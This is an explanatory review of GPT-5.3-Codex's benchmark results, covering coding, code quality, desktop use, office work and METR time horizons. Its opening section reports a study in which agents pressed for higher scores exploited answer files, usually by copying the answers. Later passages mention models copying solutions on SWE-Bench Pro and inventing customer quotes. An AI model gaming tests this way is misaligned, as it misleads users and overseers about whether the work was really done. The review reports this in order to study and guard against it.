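A test score can be falsely reassuring because the test is stale or because the agent raised its score without doing the work. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2026) tested how often agents raise their scores this way when a user keeps asking for a higher one, in *Chasing the Public Score*.

Researchers gave 13 models 34 machine-learning tasks, such as predicting house prices. In each task, the agent edited a program that learned from training data and made predictions for a second file. The score measured how good those predictions were, but the second file also contained the correct answers. A simulated user saw only the score and demanded a higher one, for up to 30 rounds. The researchers kept a third set of data hidden to check whether the program had really improved. They counted a run as exploitation if the agent used the answers as a shortcut,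 for example by copying them into its predictions.

Exploitation occurred in 61.0% of runs with the four OpenAI GPT models and 27.3% of runs with Claude models. The rate for GPT-5.3-Codex was 91.2% (93 of 102 runs), second among the GPT models to GPT-5.4 at 97.1%. The paper's group averages imply rates of about 41% for GPT-5.2-Codex and 15% for GPT-5.2, so the rate more than doubled from GPT-5.2-Codex to GPT-5.3-Codex.

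The two Codex models mostly copied the answers, while Claude models more often used them to train their programs. On the hidden data, GPT-5.3-Codex ranked near the middle of the 13 models. Chen and colleagues suggest this is partly because a run ends when the agent reaches a perfect score, so an agent that copies early has little time to improve its program.

GPT-5.4 decided which runs were exploitative. It agreed with human reviewers on 197 of 214 rounds and mostly erred by missing cases, so the true rates may be higher. On the other hand, the standard instructions told the models that the file contained the answers and did not forbid using them. Clearer instructions made a large difference in a smaller test of GPT-5.3-Codex and three other models, with 12 runs for each version:

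| Instructions | Runs with exploitation |
|---|---|
| Standard | 12 of 12 |
| Treat the answers as a held-out test, not as training data | 9 of 12 |
| Do not use the answers for training, tuning or prediction | 1 of 12 |

The user's tone also affected how often the models exploited the answers. By the fifth round, they had done so in 3 of 12 runs with mild requests for improvement and in 9 with the standard, more insistent messages.

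GPT-5.3-Codex also checks its own work in ordinary use, with tests it can read and edit. Chen and colleagues used their own simple harness and only machine-learning tasks, so their 91.2% figure does not estimate how often the model cheats when fixing bugs. But a high score is weak evidence of good work if the agent could have accessed the answers, as models did when they copied solutions on SWE-Bench Pro. Users can reduce the risk by explicitly forbidding the shortcut and by keeping some tests or data where the agent cannot read them.

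### Upgrading packages and building applications

*SWE-Chain* (2026) presents a coding benchmark in which, unlike in most, mistakes can accumulate from one task to the next. It covers 155 upgrades in 12 chains across nine Python packages, including Flask and pytest. For each upgrade, the agent receives a description of the changes in the next release and edits the code. The following upgrade starts from the agent's edited code.

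The researchers grade each step with the tests from the real release, which the agent cannot see. If its code has an error that stops the tests from running properly, such as a failed import, it gets one chance to repair it. In the table, "upgrade tests passed" is the share of tests for the new behaviour that the agent's code passes. Precision falls when the agent breaks things that used to work:

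precision = upgrade tests passed / (upgrade tests passed + working tests broken)

| Model and harness | Upgrade tests passed | Precision | F1 | Cost per chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Code | 60.8% | 80.6% | 68.5% | $150 |
| GPT-5.5, Codex | 57.5% | 80.1% | 64.8% | $131 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, Codex | 51.8% | 76.3% | 59.2% | $42 |
| GPT-5.4, Codex | 47.5% | 72.2% | 54.9% | $40 |
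| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Code | 44.3% | 64.9% | 50.8% | $72 |

GPT-5.3-Codex came third among the nine combinations tested. The two models ahead of it were newer, ran at xhigh effort instead of high, and cost more than three times as much. GPT-5.3-Codex beat GPT-5.4 in the same harness, as it had on Terminal-Bench 2.0, and it beat Claude Opus 4.6 by a wider margin and at a lower cost. GPT-5.4 wrote the task descriptions, which might have favoured OpenAI's models, although a Claude model still came first.

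GPT-5.3-Codex's main failures were leaving almost half of the new behaviour unfinished or wrong and breaking code that already worked. Its precision of 76.3% means it broke roughly 31 working tests for every 100 upgrade tests it passed.

*Vibe Code Bench* (2026) tests how well models build complete web applications from written descriptions. GPT-5.3-Codex did best of the 16 models tested. Its applications passed 61.8% of the user workflows, compared with 53.5% for GPT-5.2 and 37.9% for GPT-5.2-Codex. The margins of error for GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.2 overlap, but the 24-point lead over GPT-5.2-Codex is far too large to be due to chance.

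GPT-5.2-Codex was better than the general model at changing existing code in Scale's runs of SWE-Bench Pro, but well behind it at building applications from scratch. GPT-5.3-Codex beat both, which is some of the best outside evidence for OpenAI's claim that it combines the strengths of its two predecessors. Even so, more than a third of the workflows in its applications failed.

### Code that gets harder to change

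An application can work and still be hard to extend. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests this by having agents write a program from scratch and then add features to it in several stages. At each stage, the agent starts a new session with only its existing code and the new requirements. One problem starts with a tool that searches Python files for a piece of text. Later stages add other programming languages, searches for code structures and automatic fixes. An agent that writes the first version for Python alone has to rewrite much of it later.

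The benchmark has 36 problems with 196 stages in total, and the researchers ran each model in its developer's own harness. No model completed every stage of any problem. In its best run, GPT-5.3-Codex passed every test at 22 stages, or 11.2%. GPT-5.5 passed 29, GPT-5.4 passed 21, and GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 passed 19 each, so most of these differences are too small to matter. GPT-5.3-Codex cost $0.66 per stage, about a fifth as much as Opus 4.6. The faster GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark passed 6 stages.

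The scores are low partly because each stage repeats all the earlier tests, so one early mistake can make every later stage fail. GPT-5.3-Codex passed 26.0% of stages when only the new tests were counted. Its pass rate on tests of the main functions was 60.7%, which suggests that it usually got the central feature right and failed on details, error handling or features from earlier stages.

Orlanski and colleagues also measured the quality of the code. One measure, erosion, shows how much of a program's complexity sits in a few complicated functions. The complexity of a function is the number of separate paths through it, and each extra condition or loop adds one. The researchers weight it by length:

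mass = complexity × √(lines of code)

Erosion is the share of the total mass in functions with a complexity above 10. Suppose a program has one function of 100 lines with a complexity of 20, and ten functions of 9 lines with a complexity of 2. The large function has a mass of 200 and the small ones have 6 each, so erosion is 200/260, or 77%. A second measure, verbosity, is the share of lines that are duplicates or match known patterns of wasteful code.

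| Source of the code | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| 473 open-source projects | 0.34 | 0.19 |

The comparison with open-source projects is rough, because the agents wrote small new programs and most of the projects are established software. The trend over time is more informative. Erosion increased in 77% of the agents' runs and 53% of the projects. Instructions to avoid wasteful and overcomplicated code lowered GPT-5.3-Codex's erosion to 0.42 and its verbosity to 0.31, and it still passed 22 stages. Across the models tested, however, such instructions mostly improved the initial code and did little to slow its decline.

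Developers often try to reverse this decline by cleaning up code without changing what it does. *SWE-NFI* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 188 clean-up tasks from real Python projects. The researchers checked that important behaviour had survived, then scored the improvement with 92 automatic rules for qualities such as documentation, naming and complexity.

GPT-5.3-Codex in Codex preserved the behaviour in 64.8% of its valid outputs, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code did so in 70.0%. But Claude Code produced more invalid outputs, such as files that were not valid Python. If those count as failures, the two are nearly tied, at about 64% for Codex and 66% for Claude Code. The much older GPT-4.1 also reached 64% in the Aider harness, but under 5% in another harness, mini-SWE-agent. These results may depend more on the harness than on the model.

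When GPT-5.3-Codex preserved a program's behaviour, its improvements were on average larger than the original developers' in three of the five categories. They were smaller in the other two, documentation and simplifying the program's logic. On logic, it gained 1.5 points on tasks in a single file but only 0.4 on tasks across several files.

### From passing tests to usable code

A maintainer has to approve any change to an open-source project. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, studied how often maintainers would approve solutions that had already passed a benchmark's tests. In *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 solutions to SWE-bench Verified tasks without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one.

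Maintainers can disagree about good code, so METR also gave them 47 human solutions that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers approved only 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 0.68, which turns a rate of 34% into 50%. Even after this adjustment, the models' approval rates were on average 24 percentage points lower than their test scores, and the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the solutions that passed the tests.

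Some of the rejected solutions failed to fix the problem or broke other code. Others worked but were too long or ignored the project's conventions, which tests rarely check. The models had only one attempt, but a human programmer can usually revise a change after a review. METR therefore does not treat the gap as a fixed limit on what models can do.

The study covered GPT-5 and four Claude models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5. It did not include GPT-5.3-Codex, although METR separately measured how long a task that model can complete (*Progress Report*, 2026). Halving the model's SWE-Bench Pro score would therefore be a mistake. The human solutions in METR's sample changed about 17 lines on average, far fewer than in SWE-Bench Pro, and larger changes give a maintainer more to object to. A newer model may also write better code. METR found GPT-5 substantially weaker than the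 Claude models on code quality, but in tests by Orlanski and colleagues, GPT-5.3-Codex's code was less eroded than that of all four Claude models and about as verbose.

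## Using a desktop, browsing the web and doing office work

In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-5.3-Codex was far better than its predecessors at operating a desktop and about as good as GPT-5.2 at producing office documents such as slide decks and spreadsheets. It still failed at least a quarter of short desktop tasks and almost half of the tasks that combine several online tools. These results support a narrower claim than the one OpenAI made at launch, when it said the model made Codex an agent that could do "nearly anything developers and professionals can do on a computer".

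### How a model uses a mouse

An agent operates a desktop with the same kind of loop it uses to fix a bug, except that the results come back as screenshots. OpenAI's developer guide *Computer use* describes the steps. The harness sends the model a task, and the model often requests a screenshot first. The model then returns one or more actions, such as clicking at a certain point, typing or scrolling. The harness carries them out and sends back a new screenshot.

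In one test task, an agent has a picture open in the image editor GIMP and must fill the background layer with green without changing the object layer. It might click the background layer in a list at the side of the screen, pick green, choose the fill tool and click on the picture. To click the layer, the agent has to give its position in pixels. If it clicks slightly too high, it may select the object layer instead, and it can only find out from a later screenshot.

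The task comes from OSWorld, a benchmark on which Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested the models of the time. They examined 550 failed attempts by agents built on GPT-4V, an OpenAI model from 2023, and found inaccurate clicks in more than 75% of them. The agents often had a sound plan but clicked in the wrong place, which could open a window they could not close.

### What OSWorld-Verified tests

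OSWorld has 369 tasks on Ubuntu, a version of the Linux operating system. The tasks use free programs such as the Chrome browser, the LibreOffice office suite and the Thunderbird email program, and about a quarter of them need more than one program. When the agent stops, a script checks the final state of the computer, regardless of how the agent reached it. For a spreadsheet task, the script might compare the saved file with a correct one, and for a browser task it might check that Amazon's cookies are gone. Thirty of the tasks are impossible, and the agent passes those by saying they can't be done.

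The "Verified" version dates from July 2025. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) describes fixes for about 300 problems, including websites that had changed, unclear instructions and scripts that rejected correct work. Evaluators may leave out the eight tasks that depend on Google Drive, which reduces the total to 361.

The usual human score of about 72% comes from the original study, in which Xie and colleagues gave the tasks to computer science students who had basic computer skills but had not used the programs before. The students completed 72.36% of the tasks, with a median time of 112 seconds. They succeeded on 85% of the tasks that took less than a minute but only half of those that took more than three minutes.

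OpenAI published two sets of scores for GPT-5.3-Codex, one at launch and one a month later with GPT-5.4.

| Model | February 2026 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 64.7% | 74.0% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 38.2% | – |
| GPT-5.2 | 37.9% | 47.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | – | 75.0% |

At launch, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 26.5 points higher than GPT-5.2-Codex, a lead of about 96 tasks out of 361. The margin of error on the difference is roughly 7 points, so chance cannot explain it. This is the model's largest benchmark gain in the launch announcement, twice its gain on Terminal-Bench 2.0.

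The improvement in desktop use is also hard to explain as the result of merging GPT-5.2-Codex and GPT-5.2. Those models scored almost the same, and neither was strong at desktop tasks, so the improvement probably came from new training.

### Why the score rose to 74%

OpenAI explained the March figure in a footnote. GPT-5.3-Codex reached 74.0% with a new API setting that keeps screenshots at their original resolution.

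Without that setting, OpenAI's servers shrink large images. According to OpenAI's *Images and vision*, models such as GPT-5.3-Codex receive an image as square patches of 32 by 32 pixels, and this model's limit is 1,536 patches. OSWorld's standard screen measures 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, which takes 60 × 34 = 2,040 patches. The servers first calculate how far to reduce its width and height:

scale = √(32² × 1,536 / (1,920 × 1,080)) ≈ 0.87

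Fitting the result to whole patches lowers the scale to about 0.86. The model then receives an image of roughly 1,650 by 928 pixels, which has 26% fewer pixels than the original. A button 16 pixels wide shrinks to 14, and small text may blur. The new setting allows 10,000 patches, so the screenshot keeps its original size.

Shrinking a screenshot can also put clicks in the wrong place if the model's positions on the smaller picture aren't converted to positions on the real screen. Without conversion, a click aimed at a point 1,800 pixels from the left edge lands about 250 pixels short. OpenAI's guide warns developers who shrink screenshots themselves about this problem. Xie and colleagues suspected a similar mismatch when the agents they tested did worse at lower resolution.

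OpenAI didn't say how much each effect contributed. Its guide reports strong performance with screenshots reduced to 1,600 by 900 pixels, slightly smaller than in the calculation above. That advice is for GPT-5.4 and later models, but it suggests that a modest loss of detail doesn't necessarily lower the score by nine points if the positions are right.

Developers may not have been able to get the higher score. OpenAI's documentation lists the full-resolution setting only for GPT-5.4 and later models. For those using GPT-5.3-Codex through the API, 64.7% may be the more realistic figure.

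GPT-5.2's score also rose, by 9.4 points compared with 9.3 for GPT-5.3-Codex. The footnote does not mention GPT-5.2, but its score most likely rose because OpenAI tested it with the same setting. If so, GPT-5.3-Codex leads by about 27 points with either setting. Comparing scores from different settings would put its lead at 36 points if only GPT-5.3-Codex had the full-resolution screenshots, and 17 if only GPT-5.2 did.

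### What the desktop score means

A score of 74.0% is slightly above the human 72.4%, and OpenAI described GPT-5.4's 75.0% as surpassing human performance. The comparison is weak because the students were new to the programs and worked on the tasks before XLANG Lab repaired them. An accountant who uses spreadsheets every day would presumably do better. The 1.6-point difference is also smaller than the margin of error on the model's score, which is almost 5 points either way.

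Epoch AI reviewed every OSWorld task and found most of them simple by human standards. The median task needs six actions, such as clicks or keystrokes, and only 12% need more than 20. About 10% of the tasks have serious errors, and many others are ambiguous. For example, one task is to align a text box to the right, which could mean moving the box or the words inside it. A model that can use the software may fail such a task because it chose the wrong interpretation.

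The score can reflect an agent's skill with commands and scripts as well as its clicking. According to Epoch AI, an agent can do about 15% of the tasks entirely in a terminal. In another 30%, it can replace much of the clicking with commands and short Python programs. For example, it can fill the blank cells in a spreadsheet by editing the file with a script. *Towards Universal Digital Agents* (2026) also reports that coding agents such as Codex can solve many of the benchmark's visual tasks through the command line.

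A coding model has an advantage on those tasks, but scripts probably don't account for the whole gain. GPT-5.2-Codex could write scripts too, and it did no better than the general model. Sharper screenshots helped GPT-5.3-Codex, so its score also depends on how well it reads the screen, although OpenAI's totals don't show how much.

Newer models score well above these results. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official rankings from August, lists Claude Fable 5 at 86.0%. XLANG Lab has released a harder benchmark with 108 tasks. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, according to Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0*, compared with less than two minutes in the original benchmark.

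### GDPval and the quality of office work

GDPval tests the finished product rather than how the model operates the computer. OpenAI built it from the work of professionals with an average of 14 years' experience (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, *GDPval*, 2025). Its 1,320 tasks, 220 of them public, cover 44 occupations in the nine largest sectors of the US economy. An average task takes a professional about seven hours. The model gets a request, often with reference files, and has to return a product such as a sales presentation, an accounting spreadsheet or a staff schedule for a clinic.

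An expert in the same occupation then compares the model's work with a professional's, without being told which is which. This takes more than an hour on average. The score is the share of comparisons in which the expert prefers the model's work or rates the two as equal:

score = (wins + ties) / comparisons

GPT-5.3-Codex scored 70.9%, meaning that experts judged its work at least as good as the professional's in that share of comparisons. The score doesn't measure how often the model completed a job correctly, because an expert can prefer the less flawed of two flawed documents. Patwardhan and colleagues found that two experts reached the same verdict only 71% of the time.

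The score depends on custom skills, which are packaged instructions and scripts that an agent can load for a particular kind of work. Patwardhan and colleagues raised GPT-5's success rate by 5 points with instructions to check its documents carefully and look at them as images. OpenAI said the skills for GPT-5.3-Codex were similar to those behind its earlier GDPval results, so they may not have given it an advantage over GPT-5.2. A user who gives Codex the same request without these skills may get worse work.

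OpenAI's announcement also includes samples of the model's work. OpenAI selected them, so they can show what the model can produce but not how often it does so. There is little published evidence about its slides. OpenAI reported that human raters preferred GPT-5.4's presentations to GPT-5.2's 68.0% of the time, but it gave no such figure for GPT-5.3-Codex. On OpenAI's internal test of spreadsheet financial models that a junior investment banker might build, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 79.3% and GPT-5.2 scored 68.4%.

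### Did the general knowledge carry over?

GPT-5.2 also scored 70.9% on GDPval, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* says that human experts did the judging. The tie is OpenAI's main evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex kept GPT-5.2's professional knowledge.

If OpenAI used the 220 public tasks, the margin of error on the difference is up to about 9 points, so either model could be several points better despite their matching scores. GPT-5.3-Codex also ran at a higher reasoning effort (xhigh) than GPT-5.2 (high), and Patwardhan and colleagues found that more effort improved the scores of earlier OpenAI models.

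Models with equal total scores can also differ by kind of work. GDPval scores depend on formatting and attention to instructions as well as knowledge, and a model that is strong at programming could gain on spreadsheets what it loses on legal documents. OpenAI published other results with GPT-5.4 that provide more detail.

| Test | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 70.9% | 70.9% | 83.0% |
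| Investment banking models | 79.3% | 68.4% | 87.3% |
| OfficeQA (questions about documents) | 65.1% | 63.1% | 68.1% |
| FinanceAgent (financial research) | 54.0% | 59.5% | 56.0% |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 92.6% | 92.4% | 92.8% |

The two models are level on GPQA Diamond, the closest of these benchmarks to a plain test of knowledge. GPT-5.3-Codex is ahead on the banking modeling tasks, where skill with formulas helps, and behind on FinanceAgent. Together, the scores make a large loss of general knowledge unlikely.

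GPT-5.4 scored 12 points higher on GDPval only a month later. Matching GPT-5.2 therefore left plenty of room for improvement.

### Online tools and web research

Toolathlon tests whether an agent can complete a task using several real tools and online services. In an example from OpenAI, the agent must read emails, extract students' attached assignments, upload and grade them, and record the results in a spreadsheet. An early mistake can spoil every later step. For instance, an agent that overlooks one email leaves a student without a grade.

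GPT-5.3-Codex scored 51.9% on Toolathlon, and GPT-5.4 scored 54.6%. OpenAI gives GPT-5.2's score as 46.3% in one table and 45.7% in another on the same page, without explaining the difference. GPT-5.3-Codex therefore improved on GPT-5.2 by about 6 points, much less than it did on OSWorld-Verified.

BrowseComp tests persistence in web research. Its answers are hard to find, so an agent usually has to search many times and combine what it learns. An invented example might ask for a town whose mayor once played professional football and whose library burned down in the 1950s. A single search is unlikely to find the town, but a candidate is fairly easy to check.

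On BrowseComp, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 77.3%, compared with 65.8% for GPT-5.2 and 82.7% for GPT-5.4. It came close to GPT-5.2 Pro, which scored 77.9% and costs 12 times as much per token. Some of the differences may come from changes in the testing conditions. OpenAI tested GPT-5.4 later than GPT-5.2, after its search system and the web had changed. OpenAI also blocked websites that contain the benchmark's answers, with a longer list for GPT-5.4.

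BrowseComp measures how well an agent finds information on the web, not how well it operates a website to do things like book a trip or fill in a form. OpenAI reported results for GPT-5.4 on two benchmarks that test operating websites, WebArena-Verified and Online-Mind2Web, but none for GPT-5.3-Codex.

### "Nearly anything"

The results support OpenAI's claim fairly well if it is about the range of work the model can attempt, since one model wrote software, edited images, built financial spreadsheets and answered difficult research questions. But OpenAI's numbers contradict the claim if it means that a professional could hand over nearly any computer task and expect it done. Even with full-resolution screenshots, GPT-5.3-Codex failed 26% of desktop tasks, most of which take a person a few minutes, and it failed 48% of the tasks on Toolathlon.

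The tests also leave out much of what professionals do. GDPval covers only occupations whose tasks are mostly digital, and it excludes work that requires proprietary software, conversations with other people or extensive unwritten knowledge. It also gives the model the full context at the start, whereas finding out what a client wants can be a large part of an office job. Patwardhan and colleagues found that performance fell when they gave a model less context. GPT-5.3-Codex's 70.9% therefore applies to clearly described assignments that it can complete alone.

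The product also fell short of the claim. OpenAI's developer guidance for GPT-5.3-Codex lists web search, a shell and skills among the supported tools, but not the tool for controlling a screen. Developers could connect the model to a desktop through their own software, as evaluators do. Ordinary users of the Codex app got screen control on April 16, 2026, ten weeks after the launch, when OpenAI's *Codex for (almost) everything* (2026) announced that Codex could see, click and type in other apps on a user's computer. The feature worked only on Macs at first, and OpenAI had already released GPT-5.4 before announcing it.

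## Long tasks: how the model keeps going and how hard a task it can finish

At launch, OpenAI said GPT-5.3-Codex could take on long-running tasks and build complex games and apps "over the course of days". Compaction, which shortens the earlier part of a session, makes this possible. But an agent that can run for days can't necessarily finish a task that would take a person that long. METR, which estimates how hard a task each model can finish, found no improvement over GPT-5.2.

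### Compaction, step by step

A long session produces more text than fits in GPT-5.3-Codex's 400,000-token context window. A larger window would require much more computation because the model compares each token with all the earlier ones, so doubling the length of the text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons.

OpenAI's developer guide *Compaction* explains compaction using GPT-5.3-Codex as its example. The developer sets a threshold, 200,000 tokens in the example. When the session crosses it, OpenAI's servers condense the earlier material into a shorter item that keeps the important facts and reasoning. They then remove older material from the context, and the model continues from the condensed item. This can happen in the middle of a response. New messages are added after the condensed item, and the servers repeat the process when the session reaches the threshold again.

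A harness can also request compaction itself, but it must do so before the window is full, because the material it sends must still fit.

The condensed item is encrypted, so users can't check what it contains. *Codex CLI Context Management Research*, an analysis of the program's source code, reports that Codex uses this server-side method for OpenAI's models. With other companies' models, Codex writes a summary that people can read.

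*Shedding Heavy Memories* (2026) shows what such a summary keeps, using a session in which an agent fixes a login bug. Codex keeps the user's messages word for word and replaces the agent's replies, commands and command results with a note that lists the goal, the finished work, the main design decisions and the remaining steps. This reduces the conversation to four messages. The agent no longer has the long error reports, but the note records that the tests now pass. The encrypted version may keep different information.

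Some of what compaction removes may matter later. For example, an agent rebuilding an online shop's checkout might find a log early on showing that one supplier's prices already include tax. If the condensed version leaves this out, the agent may add the tax again several hours later. It could find the fact by rereading the log, but it would need a reason to look. Information that appeared only in the conversation is harder to recover. An agent that has lost its reasons for abandoning an approach, for instance, may try it again. Users can reduce this risk by having the agent write important decisions to a file.

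*Addressable Recall Compaction* (2026) describes compaction in both Codex and Claude Code as lossy, meaning it discards information. Claude Code trims the results of commands and writes a summary with nine sections. The losses can accumulate because each summary is based partly on the previous one. OpenAI warns Codex users that long conversations and repeated compactions can make the model less accurate.

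### How many compactions a long run needs

Irregular, a security company that tested GPT-5.3-Codex, used a setting that compacts the session every 100,000 tokens, a quarter of the model's window. Suppose that 10,000 tokens of instructions, user messages and condensed history remain after each compaction. That leaves room for 90,000 new tokens before the next one, so a session with n compactions can hold

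100,000 + 90,000 × n

tokens in total. A run of 3 million tokens then needs 33 compactions. With the threshold of 200,000 tokens from OpenAI's guide, it needs 15.

These numbers hold only if the 3 million tokens are all new text. A token count may also include text the harness resends with every call. If a session starts at 10,000 tokens and grows by 1,000 tokens per call, the harness will have made 91 calls and sent about 5 million input tokens by the time the prompt reaches 100,000 tokens. Counted this way, a run can use millions of tokens before its first compaction.

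A low threshold makes each call shorter, faster and cheaper, but compaction happens more often, and each time it can lose details. Compaction also changes the history near the start of the prompt, so the next call can't reuse most of the cached computation.

### The racing game and the diving game

OpenAI tested the model on long-running work by having it build two web games: a second version of a racing game from the Codex app launch, and a diving game. OpenAI supplied the requests, a "develop web game" skill and follow-up messages such as "fix the bug" and "improve the game".

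OpenAI had chosen these generic messages in advance, so the model had to find the faults in each version and choose the improvements itself. This is a harder test of independence than having a developer play each version and explain what to change.

However, each follow-up restarted an agent that had already stopped. The demonstration therefore shows that GPT-5.3-Codex could continue a project through many turns with very little guidance, but not that it would work for days after a single request.

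OpenAI published trailers and playable versions of both games, so anyone can judge the results. It didn't say how many games the model had attempted, how many follow-ups each one took or how long the model worked on them. It also didn't say whether the model started the new racing game with the old one's code.

The announcement doesn't give a cost either, and reports only that the model worked "over millions of tokens". At API prices, a run of 5 million tokens would cost between about $1, if they were all cached input, and $70, if they were all output.

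OpenAI reported nothing about the quality of the games' code. That quality would matter to a developer taking one over, because GPT-5.3-Codex's code was much more eroded than typical open-source code in tests by Orlanski and colleagues.

A build is easier to judge when it recreates existing software than when the prompt is as open as "improve the game", because the original shows what the copy should do. In April 2026, Epoch AI reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had recreated a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit on its own, a job Epoch AI believed would take a human engineer weeks.

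OpenAI's announcement also compares landing pages made by GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.2-Codex. GPT-5.3-Codex showed the yearly plan as a discounted monthly price, which made the saving clear, while GPT-5.2-Codex showed the total for the year. GPT-5.3-Codex also made a rotating display of three customer quotes, while GPT-5.2-Codex included a single quote. OpenAI presents this as evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex makes more sensible choices about details that a short request leaves out.

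One pair of pages that OpenAI selected is weak evidence, although *Vibe Code Bench* also found GPT-5.3-Codex much better than GPT-5.2-Codex at building web applications. Filling gaps can also cause problems. Unless OpenAI provided the customer quotes, the model invented them, and the owner of a real site would have to notice and replace them before publishing.

### Running time and task difficulty

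An agent can spend days on a game by making hundreds of small improvements, none of which would take a person more than an hour. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* similarly treats solving 1,000 one-hour math problems in a row as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because many people could share the work. By contrast, METR's typical long task is debugging a complex system in which each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already failed.

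A model's running time can therefore be much longer than the length of the tasks it can reliably finish. The forum commenter tdko pointed out that Anthropic had described Claude Opus 4 as working for more than seven hours, while METR's estimate for the model was 1 hour 20 minutes. Running time can also be shorter. According to METR, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an agent might take half an hour to finish a task that takes a person two hours.

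METR measures difficulty by the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human expert time, at which METR predicts a model will succeed half the time. METR (2026) stresses that the time horizon is not how long a model can work independently.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's current task set, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. Of the 228, 66 are very short tasks, 157 come from a collection called HCAST and 5 come from RE-Bench, which tests research engineering.

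To measure how long each task takes, METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to attempt it as quickly as possible. METR then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average does. If three people need 1, 2 and 4 hours, the geometric mean is the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4, or 2 hours, while the ordinary average is 2 hours 20 minutes.

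Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that 29% of the tasks use an expert's estimate of how long a human would take instead of a measured time, for example because too few people succeeded.

The agent then attempts each task several times, usually six or eight, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. METR also looks for attempts in which the agent exploited a fault in the test, and human reviewers decide whether to change the score. Finally, it fits a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from 100% towards zero as the tasks get longer:

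p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here p is the predicted chance of success, t is the human time for the task and h is the 50% time horizon. If t equals h, the formula gives one half. The slope β determines how quickly success declines on longer tasks. Setting p to 0.8 gives the 80% time horizon, the length of task at which METR predicts four successes in five attempts:

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

METR's first published figures for GPT-5.3-Codex were about 6.5 hours (390 minutes) for the 50% horizon and 47 minutes for the 80% horizon. Together they give the slope:

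β = ln 4 / ln(390 / 47) ≈ 0.655

For a two-hour task, the predicted chance of success is then

p = 1 / (1 + (120 / 390)^0.655) ≈ 0.68

or about 68%.

Models tend to solve a given task every time or never, so a developer whose two-hour task fails can't assume a 68% chance on the next attempt. In METR's example, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found that, across all the models they analysed, repeated attempts at a task all had the same result in 83% of cases. The share would have been about 60% if the attempts had been independent, with the success rates that METR's type of curve predicts.

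The formula also gives GPT-5.3-Codex a 99% horizon of only 21 seconds, far below its 50% horizon of 6.5 hours. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could change the result. The 21-second figure reflects the shape of the curve more than the model's ability. Even so, the 50% horizon is of little use to someone who needs nearly every task to succeed.

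### The result for GPT-5.3-Codex

METR added GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 to its results on February 20, 2026, fifteen days after their release. It measured a time horizon of 6 hours 30 minutes for GPT-5.3-Codex and 14 hours 30 minutes for Opus 4.6. Earlier that month, it had measured 6 hours 34 minutes for GPT-5.2, the general model that GPT-5.3-Codex was meant to build on. METR ran both OpenAI models at high reasoning effort, and it might have measured a longer horizon for GPT-5.3-Codex at xhigh, the setting OpenAI used.

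The results surprised people who had tried to predict them. One forecaster asked followers on Twitter for their estimates, which averaged 8.7 hours for GPT-5.3-Codex and 7.9 hours for Opus 4.6. The forecaster then used the models' scores on other benchmarks to guess about 8.25 hours for GPT-5.3-Codex and 8.7 for Opus 4.6. These forecasts were roughly 30% too high for GPT-5.3-Codex, a small error for this kind of measurement, but much further off for Opus 4.6. The two models had scored nearly the same on Terminal-Bench 2.0, the only benchmark on which both had been run in the same harness. tdko thought the large gap in METR's results was probably noise.

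On March 3, METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had affected all of its estimates. A penalty for steep slopes (regularization) had made every curve slightly too flat. A strong model succeeds on nearly all the short tasks, so its curve starts high, and a flatter curve takes longer to fall to 50%. The mistake had therefore made the strongest models' 50% horizons too long, and the correction reduced recent estimates by up to 20%. The 80% horizons had generally been too short.

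| Model | First published 50% horizon | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 6 h 30 min | about 5 h 50 min |
| GPT-5.2 | 6 h 34 min | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 h 30 min | 11 h 59 min |
| GPT-5.4 | – | 5 h 42 min |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 11 h 18 min |

An aggregator of benchmark results lists the corrected figure for GPT-5.3-Codex as 349.5 minutes (about 5 hours 50 minutes). This is 10% below the first estimate of 6 hours 30 minutes, a plausible effect of the correction. Some other lists still show the first estimate beside the corrected figure for Opus 4.6, which makes the gap between the two models look smaller than it is in METR's data. GPT-5.2's horizon presumably fell by a similar amount.

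The correction barely changes the worked example. With a horizon of 349.5 minutes and the same slope, the chance of success on a two-hour task falls from 68% to 67%. The correction should also make the slope steeper, which would raise that chance slightly.

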